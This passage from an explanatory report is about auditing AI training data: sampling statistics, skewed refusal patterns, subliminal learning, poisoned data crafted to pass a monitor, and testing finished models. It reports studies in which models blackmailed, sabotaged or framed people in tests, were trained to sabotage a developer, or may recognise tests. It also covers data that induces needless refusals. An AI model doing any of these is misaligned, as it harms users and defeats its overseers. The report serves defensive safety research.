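*Dual Optimal*, the earlier example of data meant to make chatbots less sycophantic, did include a human audit but didn't report its sample size. Its three fault rates (2.4%, 3.5% and 4.9%) could come from 7, 10 and 14 faults in 286 items, or from 24, 35 and 49 in 1,000. The interval for the 2.4% rate would be 1.0% to 5.0% with 286 items and 1.5% to 3.6% with 1,000.

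### What an audit report should state

Most of these problems would have been easy to avoid. A reader can recalculate an audit's result if the report contains the following information.

| Information | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the data, its size, and the number of items accepted and rejected | Check that the audit describes the data used in training, and calculate weights |
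| How the items were drawn, including the strata and the random seed | Tell whether the usual formulas apply |
| The written standard, and the default for doubtful items | Judge what the reviewers counted as bad |
| The number of reviewers, their expertise, how many read each item, and whether they saw the filter's verdict | Judge how many faults they might have missed |
| Counts of good and bad items, separately for each stratum and for accepted and rejected items | Recalculate every rate with the right denominator |
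| The confidence interval or upper bound, and the method used | See what the sample could not rule out |
| The tolerable rate, the date it was set, and any earlier audits of the same batch | Check that the developer did not choose the limit or the sample after seeing the results |

Counts are the most important part of a published audit, because readers can calculate rates and intervals from them but often cannot recover them from rounded percentages. Publishing each item's verdict is even better if the items are safe to release, because others can then regroup the results or disagree with individual decisions.

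All of this fits in a paragraph. For the running example of 100,000 accepted revisions, it might read:

> The filter accepted 100,000 of 121,580 revisions. We drew 600 of the accepted revisions as a simple random sample, using a published seed. Two reviewers, who could not see the filter's scores, each read 300. They found 11 bad revisions (1.8%; 95% Clopper–Pearson interval 0.9% to 3.3%), none of them critical (one-sided 95% upper bound 0.5%). These figures do not correct for missed errors; the reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted ones. We had set a tolerable rate of 1% beforehand, so the batch failed its first audit.

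## What can a well-run audit miss?

If reviewers read 600 randomly chosen revisions without making a mistake, and every revision meets the written standard, the upper bound on the bad-acceptance rate is 0.5%. As many as 500 of the 100,000 accepted revisions could still be bad. More reviews would lower that bound and make it easier to find a small group of identical faults, or the few hundred planted documents that can be enough to create a backdoor.

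But even if the team read all 100,000 revisions, it would learn only that each one meets the standard, not what a model will learn from the whole set. The answers might lack something the standard doesn't mention, the mix of topics might be skewed, or the text might carry a trait that no reader can see. Developers need other checks for these problems, and those checks can also miss things.

### Answers that meet the standard but train poorly

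Kutasov and colleagues ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4. In three tests with fictional scenarios, the model had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the assistant had not taken the opportunity to misbehave. If the judge was right, an audit checking the transcripts for such misbehaviour would have found no errors. Yet after training, the misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%.

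The team then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The judge applied the same test as before, but these answers were more likely to explain the ethical reasons for refusing. Training on the best version cut the rate to about 3%. The team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

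The advice conversations described at the start, in which a user, not the model, faces the dilemma, show how much one step can matter.

| Training data | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Transcripts that refuse the bait | 15% |
| Transcripts that refuse and give better reasons | about 3% |
| Advice conversations, full pipeline | about 1% |
| Advice conversations without the prompt rewrite | 2% |
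| Advice conversations without the final rewrite | 19% |

A standard that required good reasoning might have caught the weaker answers. But the researchers learned how much the reasoning mattered only by training models on both kinds of data, and they would not have learned it by reading more transcripts under the old standard.

The natural check is to train a small model on the accepted set and test the model. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes the usual practice of training a small model on each candidate dataset with the same settings and ranking the datasets by the results. Those results also depend on the settings, so the ranking may favour whichever dataset the settings happen to suit.

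Model size matters too. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally had similar effects on the predictions of large models and of models up to 175 times smaller. Models 370 times smaller were poor predictors of those effects. Even a small model that is large enough to be a good predictor may not show a problem that appears only in more capable models.

The choice of test questions can also hide a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. A developer therefore needs some tests that differ from the training data, and the earlier experiments with insecure code showed that some tests should also resemble it.

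*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked models to read a dataset and predict whether training on it would increase a particular fault, such as sycophancy. The score was how often a case where the fault increased received a higher probability than a case where it didn't, so guessing would score 50%. Frontier models scored between 48% and 65%. The best method, which combined a model's reading of the data with results from earlier training runs, scored 80%.

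That method also beat a simple vote among weaker models trained on the same data, so a trial run is not a reliable forecast either. The experiments used datasets of 1,000 examples and measured faults with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real chat data, models trained on the rest usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

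### Acceptable answers in a skewed mix

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 accepted revisions answer questions about medicines. In 1,900 of them, the user wants a dangerous dose and the answer rightly declines. In the other 100, the user asks an ordinary question and gets a good answer. The filter discarded most other good answers to ordinary questions about medicines because they mentioned doses. Among the remaining 98,000 accepted revisions, 4,900 rightly decline a request.

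Suppose every answer in a dataset meets the standard, but 95% of the answers about medicines are refusals, compared with 5% of the rest. A model trained on this dataset may learn to refuse any question about medicines.

One statistic that shows the skew is *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI). It compares how often two features occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

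NPMI = ln[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / [−ln P(x, y)].

NPMI is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. Here 2% of revisions concern medicines, 6.8% decline and 1.9% do both. If the features were unrelated, only 0.136% would do both, so the combination is 14 times as common as expected. The NPMI is 2.64/3.96, or 0.67.

A high value justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a fault. The correlation would be appropriate if nearly everyone who asked about medicines wanted a dangerous dose. To tell, the developer has to compare the accepted set with a sample of the questions users are likely to ask.

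A sample of 600 revisions would contain about 12 on medicines, and perhaps 11 of those would decline. Reviewers who recorded only "good" or "bad" would report no errors, however many revisions they read. If they also recorded the topic and whether the answer declined, they could estimate from those 12 that between 62% and 99.8% of revisions on medicines decline, which would be enough to alert them to a problem.

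*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fault in the training data of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its data. About 250 of some 940,000 examples correct a false claim about an invention. For instance, a user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the assistant replies that he didn't. From these examples, Tülu 3 also learned to deny true claims, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of the corrections, or adding questions about real inventions with correct answers, made the false denials less common.

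A random sample of 600 would have only a 15% chance of including one of those 250 examples, and reviewers would rightly mark that example as good. Style can cause similar trouble. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody requested.

A situation may also be missing from the data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on answers that were appropriate for their subject, after removing the few that a judge considered misaligned (generally fewer than 1%). They then asked the models about a related subject where the same behaviour would be wrong. The ranges below cover the four models.

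| Subject of the training data | Subject of the test | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex for breeding | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29–51% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 12–31% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | Advice on physical safety | 6–26% | 17–31% |

For privacy, adding good answers on the missing subject reliably solved the problem, but adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not. The experiment probably exaggerates the risk for ordinary datasets, since each training set covered one narrow subject and the researchers wrote the test questions to resemble it. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

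Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the blackmail in their tests to a gap of this kind. Most of the alignment data for Claude 4 was ordinary chats, but the tests gave the model tools such as email. Adding tool descriptions to the training chats improved behaviour in the tests, even though the model didn't need the tools in those chats.

Comparing distributions can reveal many of these faults. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into about 61,500 concepts and labels each text with the ones it contains. This let them compare how often each concept appears in two datasets, or calculate the NPMI of every pair of concepts within one dataset. When they planted a few odd combinations in a set of 1,000 texts, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, this method found them. A language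 model that read the same texts found them in some shuffles of the data but not others.

With that many concepts, there are about 1.9 billion pairs. Jiang and colleagues narrowed the list by ignoring pairs with similar meanings, but people still have to decide which of the remaining pairs matter. The comparison also can't reveal a gap that both datasets share. For example, comparing Anthropic's training chats with old chat logs wouldn't have revealed the shortage of tool use, because neither would have contained much of it.

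### Traits that readers cannot see

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from text that has no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

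Gisler and colleagues ran a test closer to revision. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. One judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a second judge later rejected only about 2% of those it checked. They trained students on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared them with students whose teacher had no favourite animal.

The preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11. Elephants and wolves gained 2 to 3 points, and the result for owls could have been chance. When the teacher paraphrased insults about its own favourite animal, the effect was about as strong (18 points for dolphins and 13 for eagles). The researchers read paraphrases that the second judge had flagged. They found no systematic change of meaning in the unrelated sentences, and only nine insults that the teacher had softened or reversed. They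 did not have people check the paraphrases more broadly, so small differences in meaning may remain, but a reviewer would have little reason to reject the paraphrases.

Subliminal learning does not occur in every model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen and Gemma but found almost none in Ministral. The size of the effect also varied greatly. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in 78% of answers, up from 0.06%, while some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

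*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more important limit. LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. In the paper's experiments, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when all of the model's parameters were trained. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, differed between training and testing. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers with its training prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

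These results make subliminal learning less alarming for a developer who trains the whole model. They also mean that a test with the wrong system prompt could miss a trait the model has.

Comparing distributions is little help here. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a trait-carrying teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would correctly pick out the teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better.

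Gisler and colleagues suggest tracing where the data came from and testing the model that wrote it. A developer could also generate the data with a model whose base model differs from the student's, since most demonstrations of subliminal learning require teacher and student to share one. A model that trains on its own revised answers is in effect both teacher and student.

Testing the model that wrote the data finds only traits that someone thought to test for, and choosing a writer with a different base model from the one being trained does not fully prevent traits from passing between them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different kinds of model through ordinary language. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related effect, also seen across different models, in which the choice of examples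 from existing preference data carries the trait. An automatic filter also chooses examples, so a developer should probably trace and test the filter as well as the writer.

If the developer already suspects a trait, it can try to find the responsible examples with *data attribution*, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with three animals each. For one model's preference for dogs, the top-ranked 30% of examples produced the full effect. The ranking worked less well for the same model's preference for elephants, and in another model it was nearly useless for every animal except dogs.

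Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a method for traits that nobody has identified in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They have one teacher model write several datasets for different tasks, train a fresh copy of the same model on each, and record how its parameters change. The changes caused by learning skills should vary from task to task, while a trait present in all of the teacher's writing should cause nearly the same change every time.

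For example, suppose three datasets move the model by 10, 2 and 6 units in a direction linked to a skill, and by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 in a direction linked to a trait. The average change is six times larger for the skill. But dividing each average by its variance gives 6/10.67 = 0.56 for the skill and 1/0.02 = 50 for the trait, so the trait dominates. The full method also accounts for correlations between directions. The researchers can then exaggerate the rescaled change and see what the model starts talking about.

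The method recovered animal preferences across seven tasks. However, it always returns a direction, even if there is no trait, so people have to interpret the result. It can also fail if the trait varies between datasets or helps the model do the tasks.

### Data written to pass screening

The problems so far can arise by accident, but someone could also design data to get past a filter. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model given enough attempts could write training data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's own and still made a small research model misaligned.

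Human reviewers might notice something that the monitor missed, but a developer shouldn't rely on this. Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win approval made its wrong answers harder for people to spot. Reading more items will not help if the harmful ones look acceptable individually.

Records of where each revision came from make it possible to exclude data from unknown sources. They should also show how many times the pipeline rewrote each answer before the filter accepted it, because rewriting until an answer passes may favour whatever the filter fails to detect, even if nobody intends it. These records offer no protection when the problem comes from the trusted model that wrote the data.

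### Testing the finished model

Evaluating the final model can catch a fault from any of these sources, because it examines the model's behaviour rather than its data. Anthropic (2026) tested its process on five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of the others.

This is encouraging, but three successes are consistent with a process that catches only 37% of such models, and none of the sabotaging models had been trained to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related concerns about its current models. They may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and they may misbehave in particular contexts that are harder to find than the company expects.

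Bakman and colleagues' results show that a general test can easily miss such a context. The models trained on animal breeding gave misaligned answers to at most 1.8% of a standard set of questions, but to between 29% and 51% of questions about equal treatment of men and women.

If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 conversations, a team needs about 30,000 random test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. A larger sample makes rare misbehaviour easier to find, but it can't reveal behaviour that depends on a situation missing from the sample. Murray and colleagues therefore built a tool that searches for such situations by combining features of prompts and focusing on combinations that cause trouble. In one case it found, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer.

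The researchers used a second tool to look for the cause of such failures in Tülu 3's training data. It found examples with similar responses, then checked which features their prompts shared, which let the researchers trace the unwanted code to formal vocabulary. The search requires access to the training data, and it can't start until someone has noticed a failure, when the developer has already paid to train the model.
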